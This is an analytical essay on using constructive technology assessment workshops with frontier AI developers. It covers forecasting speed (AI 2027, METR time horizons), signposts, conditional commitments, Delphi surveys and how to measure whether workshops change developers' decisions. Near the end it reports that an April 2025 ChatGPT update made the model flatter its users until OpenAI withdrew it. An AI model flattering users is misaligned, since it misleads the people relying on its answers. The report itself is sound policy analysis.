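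Rip replied that analysts can reason from present commitments and dependencies, because these limit what can happen next. Nobody knows what hospitals will do with AI in 2035, but a hospital that has just signed a five-year contract for a records system will probably add AI to that system before it buys another. Rip also argued that an anticipation can be useful even if it doesn't come true. For example, a union might warn that nurses will have no time to check AI summaries, and the hospital might respond by hiring enough staff to prevent the problem.

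Dependencies are a weaker guide in AI than they were in food packaging, since a new model can remove one within months. Rip's reply is therefore a better argument for looking one or two years ahead than for looking ten. People can also defend almost any failed scenario by claiming it served as a warning. An organiser can make that defence harder to abuse by writing down beforehand who would have to act to prevent the bad outcome.

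Even if Rosenberg is right, imagined futures are worth studying because people act on them now, as they do on developers' promises. Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019), in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, point out that such stories can make one option look inevitable. An analyst can ask whose wishes a story expresses and which alternatives it leaves out, including solutions that use less technology or none. Lösch and colleagues also warn that assessors help shape these futures. If a workshop scenario shows AI replacing most office staff, some employers may adopt it as their plan.

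### Remote speculation and present promises

Nordmann and Rip complained that speculative ethics had little to do with the choices laboratories faced. Nordmann had earlier described how such arguments go wrong. A writer says that if a technology could do something, then society would face a serious problem, and by the end readers treat the possibility as a fact that demands their attention. The Ashby scenario about the end of all jobs carried this risk, since participants could discuss what work is for without asking whether that could happen.

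In nanotechnology, organisers could safely treat human enhancement as remote for years. It is harder to tell what is remote in AI. Some of the academics Field interviewed in 2025 had hardly considered automated AI research, and a year later outside evaluators were trying to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Organisers would do better to choose topics that require somebody to make a decision now than to judge topics by how strange or distant they seem. For example, a developer can decide this month who may switch off a model it uses internally, even if the emergency that would require a shutdown never happens.

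When enthusiasm is high, the organiser also has to choose between promises before anyone knows which are inflated. Forecasts for 2025 suggest that discounting them all by the same amount would not work. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), survey respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same group underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. An organiser should therefore examine claims about abilities separately from claims about the market.

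### Nine months of preparation

Van Merkerk's project on lab-on-a-chip technology lasted nine months, which was fast by the standards of CTA. A similar project in AI would start with one generation of models and finish with another. METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of the difference. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) over *t* days of preparation.

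The doubling time is uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put it at about 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic put it at roughly four months.

| Preparation time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
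|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Nine months | 2.6 times | 4.8 times | 8.5 times |
| Eighteen months | 6.9 times | 23 times | 71 times |

Suppose the analyst starts interviewing when models can do two-hour tasks. When the participants meet nine months later, models would be able to do tasks of between five and 17 hours. A scenario in which a hospital clerk hands over one letter at a time might by then need to have the clerk handing over one or two days' work.

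An organiser cannot easily find out which column applies. In March 2026 METR lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% after correcting its method. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that limit. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than for METR's tasks, but two or three times shorter for typical internal work at AI companies. None of these figures measures how fast a model is improving at summarising patients' records.

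Organisations also change more slowly than models do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a model's first demonstration of an ability from its use in practice and from any large change in society, because these may be years apart. In the story of Alder and Birch, the yearly hospital contracts and the regulator's lack of testers could outlast several models. An organiser could therefore spend most of the nine months on such dependencies and add the technical details in the last few weeks.

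### How AI 2027 compares with events

A few published scenarios for AI are now old enough to check against events. The best known is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story in which an AI company automates its own research and superintelligence follows during 2027. The writers aimed for predictive accuracy but called the story one of many possible futures. In April 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. These views are compatible because a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think a later date is more likely than not.

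Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that a vague scenario is more likely to be true but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine. The detail allowed the AI Futures Project to grade its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026. Some of the results were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
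| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over other developers | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among American companies |

The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on the measures it could count was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, and in July 2026 it put the figure closer to 75%. The estimate depends on the method of averaging. Taking the mean of the individual predictions would have given 75% in February too, but seven of those 15 predictions concerned computing power. One measure of coding ability came out at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the original graph contained an error.

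The writers also graded their own work. In a discussion of the grades on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, got a very low grade mainly because they had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025, rather than because it had grown slowly since then.

If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the story's step from automated coding to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But on 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, estimating that AI progress was about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to three times). It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines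 Update* (2026) that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the story.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. The estimate also rests on well-specified tests, and the earlier grades covered other measures, so the forecasts did not simply go from too fast to too slow. Even so, an organiser who began nine months of preparation in February 2026, after reading the grades, would have held the workshop just as the same forecasters were moving their dates forward.

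### How "Plateau" compares with events

The Centre for Future Generations published "Plateau" as one of five scenarios and did not assign it a probability, so events cannot prove it wrong as they could a forecast. They can still show what a workshop would have missed by using only this scenario. In "Plateau", general-purpose agents remain slow and unreliable in 2025, while specialised coding agents spread. By late 2026, investors have lost interest and progress has levelled off.

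The part about agents in 2025 was close. The AI Futures Project found that agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year by September. The Centre for Future Generations also imagined models improving remarkably at tasks that software can check, but not becoming as good at others. Redwood Research's estimate of a twentyfold difference between kinds of task fits that idea well.

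Progress did not level off, at least at Anthropic, if METR's estimate is roughly right. Investors do not seem to have lost interest either, since AI companies' revenue was ahead of even the predictions in *AI 2027*, according to the exchange at Second Thoughts. But in the ending with the cyberattacks, progress picks up again in mid-2027, after a company's last large gamble on scale succeeds. A workshop could still usefully discuss who would protect small businesses and local governments from such attacks, because the answer does not depend on whether progress levelled off first.

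### How far forecasters disagree

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), agrees with moving the forecast earlier but thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting.

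The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and people with a good forecasting record ("superforecasters") in April and May 2026 and obtained much later dates. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which is AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could stop needing human researchers well before AI outperforms most judges and teachers. The survey also came before METR's study of Anthropic. In another report that year, the institute judged that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

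Forecasts also change often. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked with the *AI 2027* team and expected slower progress, recounts that the team moved towards its view during 2025 and back again in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise when they learn something new, but an organiser who tied a scenario to the latest median would have had to rewrite it several times in two years.

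A new test result will not always settle a disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone may expect AGI late because they expect test scores to rise slowly, or because they think the scores say little about progress towards it. Two people who disagree about how much the scores show could predict the same scores for next year and still expect AGI decades apart. The organiser can ask participants beforehand which reason they hold, so that they do not spend an afternoon arguing about a benchmark that neither side considers decisive.

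Averaging the forecasts would be a mistake. The midpoint between 2027 and 2050 is late 2038, a date that neither group proposed, and a scenario set then would leave out both the haste that the early date would require and the long adjustment that the late one would allow. It would be better to write one scenario for each forecast and ask which present decisions would differ. If a hospital would want the same contract clause in both scenarios, the participants can discuss the clause without agreeing on the date.

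### Planning for several speeds

Some recent proposals for public bodies do not rely on a single forecast of AI progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) asks institutions to make rules that would remain usable if progress slowed, continued at about its present rate or accelerated substantially. Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans in general, rejecting those that would take too long if the decisive events came in 2027 and those that have no fallback if the events came later.

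*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) offers a way to do this without dates. The analyst starts with something AI can already do or is starting to do, then makes the AI more independent in three steps while keeping the rest of the case the same. At each step, the analyst checks whether the institution's written policies still connect the activity to someone accountable for it. The first step at which they fail to do so is the policies' "breakpoint".

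The hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records could try the same exercise:

1. The model drafts a summary, and a nurse corrects it before filing it.
2. The model files the summaries itself, and a nurse reviews them at the end of the shift.
3. The model updates records all day and orders follow-up tests, and staff look only at the cases it flags.

If the hospital's policy holds "the nurse who files the summary" responsible for mistakes, the policy stops working at the second step. The hospital can fix that wording whether the second step comes next spring or in ten years. But the university method involves only comparing documents, not asking people how they would respond. In a CTA workshop, the developer could say which step the next product would make possible, and the nurses could say what they would do if the hospital tried to introduce it.

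The scenarios can cover only a few speeds. Writing each of te Kulve's three stories at three speeds would make nine, too many for participants to read properly in one afternoon. An organiser could keep the three interventions and vary the speed in only one story.

### Signposts and conditional plans

Workshop participants who cannot agree on how fast AI will develop can still agree on which developments to watch for. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project write a concrete trajectory, later check whether and how fast events are following it, and adjust their expectations. A workshop could attach four or five observable signposts to each scenario and compare them with events some months later.

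An important signpost may be hard to observe. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), the forecasters give uplift the most weight, partly because they have a clearer idea of how high it would be when AI can replace a company's programmers, but they concede that the time horizon is easier to measure. Estimates of uplift vary greatly. METR's randomised trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers, whereas the median answer from Anthropic's staff was later that AI had doubled their coding speed. Both findings may be right, because the programmers, tools and methods were different. Outsiders tracking uplift would also depend on companies that can redact the evidence.

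Hospitals and unions therefore need signposts they can see for themselves. Nurses could record what share of AI summaries they have to correct, and a purchasing department would notice if a supplier offered a discount to customers that drop human checks. These signposts may come late, because they appear only once a product is in use, but no company can withhold them.

A conditional plan specifies what somebody will do when a signpost appears. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" of AI developers, who promise certain safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Because the test results trigger the safeguards, the company does not have to predict when it will need them. Mengesha points out that these policies have no triggers for events that cross from one field to another, such as a cyberattack that disables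 the safety systems of a biology laboratory. Anthropic's policy also allows it to relax the safeguards if another developer crosses the same threshold without them, so the commitment can weaken when competition is most intense.

A trigger also has to match the decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing security measures on what a model can do in pre-release tests, because waiting for deployment would be too late. A hospital could reasonably wait to plan its staffing until it decides to buy the product. The dispute in Washington over automatic policies showed that participants may agree on a threshold and still doubt that legislators would act on it in advance.

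Some preparation can begin without waiting for a trigger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that governments can more easily define what they must be able to do in a crisis than compare the risks of different futures. In the Medicare case, an inbox that someone read at night would have been useful regardless of which company's agent had entered the portal or how advanced the agent was.

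### Short sessions, repeated

Another response to the speed of AI is to meet more often. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and followed its April update with others in August and November. The November update came out five days after METR's study, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. Forecasters working full time on AI can react within a week, but with little time to check their work.

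A CTA organiser could hold a full first workshop and then two-hour sessions every three months. At the doubling times in the table, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2 between sessions. The participants would check the signposts, update outdated technical assumptions, and ask each party whether it still intended to do what it had said. The analyst would have to stay in contact with the developers throughout, as Robinson did, because a newcomer could not learn the dependencies from scratch each quarter.

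Repeated sessions take more time from people who are already hard to recruit. Van Merkerk asked his participants for one day, and four further two-hour sessions would double that. If a company sends a different employee each time, nobody from the company can explain why its plans changed. A company that knows the questions in advance may also have its communications staff write the answers. A short written survey between meetings would take less time.

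### A Policy Delphi on European AI governance

A Delphi survey collects answers from experts in several rounds without telling them who else is taking part. It traditionally aims at consensus, but a Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the arguments for different policies and the reasons people disagree. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi to study the future of AI regulation in the European Union. They invited 203 experts in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

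In the first round, the researchers asked how likely and how desirable various developments were, on scales from one to five. The table counts the two highest answers on each scale.

| Statement | Considered it likely | Considered it desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe limits on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
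| Strong international institutions will govern AI by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference a desirability-probability gap. They suggest that talk of a race to AGI contributes to it, because people come to see slower or more democratic policies as ways to lose the race. Such a gap is a good starting point for a workshop because the participants already know they want international rules, so the moderator can go straight to asking who would have to act first and what is stopping them.

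In the second round, the experts rated money and staff for enforcement the most important of six conditions for keeping the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes, and 84% considered it important. They rated regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, lowest. 80% opposed relying on industry to regulate itself. But only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, which Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge may have increased support for formal regulation. A panel with more developers might also have explained what sandboxes are good for.

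The method also depends on the same experts answering each round. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 12 answered the second, along with seven new people. A Delphi survey normally shows the panel its earlier results in full and asks members to revise their answers, but the researchers did neither because of this turnover. The survey therefore cannot show whether the experts changed their minds after reading each other's arguments, which is what an organiser would most want to know before a workshop.

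It was also slow. The first round stayed open for only three weeks, but the preprint is dated December 2025, about a year and a half after the survey. By then the European Commission had proposed loosening some of the rules that the experts wanted it to enforce. A workshop organiser could get results sooner by sending ten statements to the invited developers, regulators and users a month before they meet and asking how likely and how desirable each one is. She could then open the meeting with the statement on which the developers' answers differ most from everyone else's.

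## Whether workshops change what developers do

Developers may carry on as before even if the organiser invites the right people, gives them up-to-date scenarios and gets them to question each other. To find out whether the workshop changed what developers do, someone has to contact them again later and work out what else might have caused any change.

### What counts as success

Schot and Rip gave CTA the overall goal of a better technology in a better society, but nobody can trace that to one workshop. Suppose that ten years after a workshop on blood tests, a cheap test is in wide use and patients like it. By then insurers will have changed what they pay for, competitors will have entered and left the market, and nobody can observe the same country without the workshop. People may also disagree about whether the result is better, since a test that saves a patient a week of waiting may put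 a laboratory technician out of work. Rip and Robinson accept that even if better technology had already appeared, they could not have credited it to their exercises.

They look instead for greater reflexivity, meaning that actors and institutions take more account of how their own actions shape a technology's course. One sign they mention is that scenario and strategy workshops became a more regular activity in nanotechnology. They add that reflexivity belongs to institutions, so a few thoughtful individuals are not enough.

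For a single workshop, van Merkerk chose two effects he could look for in the participants' own work. "Broadening" means taking more parties and more kinds of issue into account. "Enriching" means better understanding how innovation happens and one's own part in it. A scientist who learns that health insurers matter has broadened her view, and she enriches it if she also realises that an insurer will want evidence of savings, which her next trial could collect. Van Merkerk expected both effects to improve innovation, but he did not test whether they did.

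### Measuring effects back at work

People in a closed meeting forget many of the constraints they work under. They speak more freely, which helps the discussion, but they also make plans that look much harder to carry out afterwards. Van Merkerk calls this the "intramural effect". Because of it, he arranged telephone interviews with all fifty participants two months after their workshops instead of relying on what they said at the time.

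Each participant prepared for the interview by rereading the scenario they had made before the workshop. The interviewer first asked whether they had started anything new and whether they now took more parties into account, then what they would change in the scenario, and finally whether they worked or talked with colleagues differently. A newspaper article or another conference could have had the same effect in the two months since the workshop, so the interviewer kept asking whether a change came from the workshop and requested examples. These follow-up questions also made it harder to give a merely polite answer.

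Some effects take longer to appear. From the evaluation researcher Bhola, van Merkerk took a distinction between three kinds of impact:

- Impact by design is what the organiser intended.
- Impact by interaction happens when the workshop combines with another event, as when two participants meet again at a conference and decide to work together.
- Impact by emergence happens when people repeat a new idea until it becomes part of ordinary practice.

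Two months is probably too short for effects to emerge. But an organiser can always say that a missing effect will come later, so it would be sensible to set a date for the final follow-up before the workshop starts.

Van Merkerk also expected the workshops to change what people understood more than what they did. Caplan's research on how people use knowledge had found that knowledge from another community mostly changes how people see a problem. When they need information to solve a practical problem, they usually ask people in their own field. A scientist may therefore learn from an insurer how health care is financed, but consult other scientists about the next experiment.

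### Results after two months

The table combines answers from the questionnaire at the end of the workshops with those from the later interviews.

| What participants reported | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in follow-up activities | Same day | 98% |
| Expected the workshop to affect their work | Same day | More than 70% |
| Would change their scenario, at least in details | Two months later | 85% |
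| Took more parties or issues into account | Two months later | 75% |
| Told colleagues different stories about the technology | Two months later | More than 70% |
| Saw collaboration differently | Two months later | About 50% |
| Had started something new | Two months later | A few people |

About a quarter of those who took more into account, or roughly nine of the fifty participants, had also changed their strategy in some way. One planned to involve more parties, such as the government, in his work. Some developers now began their talks with a social or economic need before turning to the technology. Others had stopped mentioning applications that had looked unpromising at the workshop.

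Almost nobody had acted, however. A few participants had arranged to meet or had developed an idea inside their own organisation, but no developer had started anything with an outsider. On the train home, one scientist had been full of plans for new research, but then changed nothing in the laboratory. Another said he could not change direction until his current projects ended. An evaluator could check this by calling him again when he applies for his next grant.

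The interviews also contained few signs that people looked further ahead than before. This is disappointing for a method meant to improve anticipation, but van Merkerk looked for such signs only in the changes people wanted to make to their scenarios and may have missed others.

The high percentages call for some caution. The thesis reports six indicators, but it uses the 75% who took more into account as evidence of both changed attitudes and reflection, and the 85% who would change their scenario as evidence of both new knowledge and factual learning. Changing a detail in a scenario is also an easy standard to meet. Participants assessed themselves in a conversation with members of the project that organised the workshop, and there was no comparison group of people who had made a scenario but never attended. The finding that participants had started almost nothing is more convincing, because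 they and the organiser would both have preferred the opposite result.

### Differences between the four workshops

The insider workshop that opened with participants' presentations had the weakest results. About 40% of its participants later took more parties or issues into account. Since the average for all four workshops was 75%, the figure for the other three must have been close to 87%. The share who saw collaboration differently was about 25% in that workshop, 40% in the insider workshop that voted on issues, and 60% in the mixed workshops.

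Each workshop had only 12 or 13 participants, so one person's answer moves a percentage by about eight points. The difference between 40% and 60% is two or three people, while the difference between 40% and 87% is about six and harder to dismiss. But in the 40% workshop, two sides spent a third of the time arguing about complex chips. The presentations may have caused that argument, or the mix of participants may have been bad luck. Even there, one of the people arguing told the interviewer he had learned that simple and complex applications succeed for different reasons.

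What participants learned also depended on who else was in their group. Insiders who had voted on issues mostly corrected technical points and applications in their scenarios, while members of the mixed groups changed what they had written about how doctors and patients would use the devices. An AI company that wants to know why hospitals ignore its product would therefore learn more from a mixed workshop than from another meeting with engineers.

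### A partnership a year later

In the interviews, nine participants from different workshops told van Merkerk that they had become more aware of how important health insurers are. In spring 2007, more than a year after the workshops, he telephoned one participant, Albert van den Berg, a professor of lab-on-a-chip technology at the University of Twente. Van den Berg said that a company spun off from his research group had formed a relationship with an insurer, and that the workshops had helped him understand why innovations with good technology and enough money still fail.

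This is the best evidence in the thesis that a developer and an outsider did something together. But van Merkerk helped bring it about after the workshops, and he credits the workshops only with making the parties more aware of each other. He and van den Berg had also written an article calling for scientists to meet insurers, investors and doctors. An analyst who stays in touch may achieve more than the workshop alone would, but then nobody can separate the analyst's effect from the workshop's.

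Parandian also interviewed participants after his workshops on organic electronics. They saw the workshops as a chance to look beyond their own interests, which was often new to them. The interviews show that the protected setting worked, but not whether anyone's plans changed afterwards.

### The French vine trial

In August 2010, opponents destroyed genetically modified vines grown by researchers at France's public agricultural research institute in Colmar, Alsace. The researchers had designed the field trial with local stakeholders five years earlier, so the people affected influenced what the developers did.

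The committee of local people and researchers that had followed the trial published its own account, describing the cooperation as productive. It probably was for those who took part. But the conflict over genetically modified crops was national, and people who objected to any such crop outdoors had little reason to accept conditions that others had negotiated in Colmar. Inviting some of these opponents might have warned the researchers how determined the opposition was. It would not necessarily have saved the vines, because people who oppose the whole experiment have nothing to gain from improving its design.

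An AI developer could likewise agree with a hospital and its nurses on how to introduce a model, then find that a national union rejects any use of AI in patients' records. An evaluator who looked only at the agreement would call the exercise a success. Looking only at the outcome, however, would miss that the developer had changed its plans.

### When learning and decisions come apart

Schot proposes to judge CTA by anticipation, reflexivity and social learning, and he distinguishes two orders of learning. In first-order learning, developers find out what users and regulators want and connect it to the design. In second-order learning, people question those wants. A car maker that invites drivers to try a new model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort and speed will learn that they want more of both, but not whether some of them would rather travel another way.

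His Dutch cases suggest that the deeper kind of learning does not always bring the bigger change. In the project on meat substitutes, participants looked for consensus and only first-order learning took place, yet the developers redirected their research. In the consultation on Rotterdam's harbour, disagreement forced people to question whether the harbour needed to grow, but the government still decided to build. Several firms had a commercial reason to make a better meat substitute, while nobody with power over the harbour had much reason to give up the expansion. AI companies will likewise find it much easier to take advice that improves their next product than advice not to build it.

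### The objection that CTA is undemocratic

The management scholar Audley Genus argued in 2006 for treating CTA as a form of democratic discussion. A workshop for fourteen invited people does badly by that standard, because the analyst chooses the participants and no one has elected them. Van Merkerk's workshops on medical tests also included no patients or consumers.

Rip and Robinson answer that critics are applying the wrong standard, because CTA aims to broaden technology development and make it more reflexive. They add that consulting citizens who have little or no influence over a technology can easily turn out to be an empty exercise. Schot instead regards democratic criteria as a complement to his own. He draws on Laird's work to describe two views of democracy. On the pluralist view, a process becomes more democratic as more interest groups take part and learn from it. On the direct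 view, ordinary individuals have to take part themselves, with equal access to resources and some influence on the final decision. Van Merkerk's mixed workshops made modest progress on the pluralist view, by bringing in an insurer and health professionals, and none on the direct one.

The reply is good enough for a workshop on whether doctors will find a device practical. It is weaker for a workshop with a frontier AI developer, whose choices affect many people who never decided to use its products. Such a workshop can still improve the developer's choices, but neither the organiser nor the company should present it as the public's consent.

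### The objection that the analyst serves the developers

NanoNed, a consortium of eight Dutch research institutes, funded van Merkerk's research. Its goals included strengthening nanotechnology research and passing economically useful knowledge to companies. The workshops fitted those goals. Participants scored possible products for feasibility and desirability, and success in the thesis meant contributing to better innovation. A low score could count against one product, but no round included the question of whether the field as a whole should slow down. The analyst later wrote an article with a leading scientist in the field and helped a start-up find a partner, so a critic could reasonably say that CTA had become a service to developers.

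The workshops benefited outsiders as well as developers, since a doctor and an insurer could finally talk to each other. Some participants also became less optimistic, and one revised his scenario because he now expected products to reach the market disappointingly slowly. An analyst who offers developers nothing will probably not get to meet them.

The danger would be greater at an AI company, which could offer an analyst both money and rare access. The organiser could reduce it by taking funds from elsewhere, having someone else conduct the follow-up interviews, and including "do not build this" in the list of options. The last measure requires no extra money, and a company's refusal to allow it would be informative.

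### The objection that dialogue only lends legitimacy

According to Schot, the Dutch government had recently pushed through an unpopular freight railway to Germany and wanted to restore its legitimacy when it consulted the public about Rotterdam's harbour. Participants' estimates of the extra land the harbour needed ranged from nothing to 2,000 hectares. The organisation running the consultation concluded that people generally agreed there would be a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. The non-governmental organisations that had taken part disagreed. They thought harbour companies were using land inefficiently because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted sites.

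Their attendance therefore helped support a claim they rejected. But Schot also credits the open process with the extra studies and measures, so campaign groups have to decide whether such improvements justify adding their names to the result.

Nanoscientists also accepted CTA partly because the public was worried about risks, and an AI company under similar pressure may want to be seen listening. Publicity about a workshop doesn't show whether the company changed anything. It would help if the company agreed in advance to say in writing, within, say, three months, whether it accepted each proposal and why. Participants should also be free to publish their disagreement with the organiser's report. If the company will accept neither condition, a union or patients' group might do better to stay away and say publicly why.

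### What would count as evidence at an AI company

Nobody appears to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which a stakeholder workshop led a frontier AI developer to change a release decision, a safety policy or a research plan. The accounts of the 2026 Ashby Workshops and the workshop in Washington mostly describe what participants discussed and proposed. The review of 43 games of Intelligence Rising relies largely on facilitators' memories and describes behaviour in the game. Companies may have made changes after these events without disclosing them.

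The nearest case is a survey OpenAI reported in August 2025. The company said it had asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour, and changed parts of the document where the two differed. But the respondents did not meet the developers or hear why they had written the rules as they did, and OpenAI chose which differences to act on and reported the result itself.

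A later workshop could produce stronger evidence if the company wrote down its plans beforehand. An embedded evaluator could keep the dated document, so that competitors would not see it.

| Decision | Evidence of a change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The company delays or limits a model that it had planned to release, and its internal records give a participant's argument as a reason | Bad test results, a shortage of computing power, a competitor's launch |
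| Safety policy | The new text answers a problem that nobody at the company had raised before the workshop | A new law, an incident, another consultation |
| Research plan | The company moves staff or computing power to a question that a participant asked | Researchers had already wanted to study it |

The evaluator would then interview the people who made the decision, including some who had not attended. If they had never heard of the workshop, it probably did not influence them, even if participants believe it did.

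A large company could run an experiment. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has twelve product teams and draws lots to send six to workshops in spring and six in autumn. All twelve write down their plans before the spring workshops, and in summer a reader who does not know which teams have attended counts the changes to those plans. With twelve teams, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance, and teams that talk to each other would make the difference between the two groups look smaller. The experiment would still be a better test than asking participants whether they found the day useful.

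### The influence of law, customers and staff

A regulator can compel a developer to act without persuading it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. No published CTA workshop has had such a quick and visible effect on a frontier AI product. But the authority could act only on matters the law covered, while workshop participants can discuss problems that no law covers yet.

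Legal power and dialogue can also work together. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to remove its non-profit parent's control over the business, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have gone to court, which may have given the civic leaders' arguments more weight. OpenAI's statement does not show how much each group influenced the decision.

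Customers can make a company reverse a decision within days. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because so many people complained. Before the release, some of the company's own testers had felt that something was slightly wrong with the model, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials in which users had liked it, so customer feedback had also contributed to the mistake. Companies can also take much longer to learn from customers. Schot notes that early telephone companies tried to discourage people from chatting on the line, and took some time to realise that chatting was a market.

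Staff are hard to replace, which gives them influence that a visiting nurse lacks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They were defending their chief executive rather than a safety policy, so the episode shows how much influence employees can have, but not what they will use it for. An employee who has heard a nurse describe a dangerous error might repeat the story in meetings that no outsider attends. In van Merkerk's interviews, changes in what people told their colleagues were far more common than new projects.

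Workshops can also influence developers through people who control money or rules. The Dutch PRISMA project on cleaner production affected firms directly and, according to Schot, also led ministries to shift their programmes from cleaning up pollution to preventing it. Similarly, if a hospital's purchasing manager learned at a workshop that the developer could cheaply record every AI summary that nurses correct, she could require this in the next contract. The developer would then change the product because of the contract, so an evaluator would have to ask the hospital where the clause came from to trace the change to the workshop.
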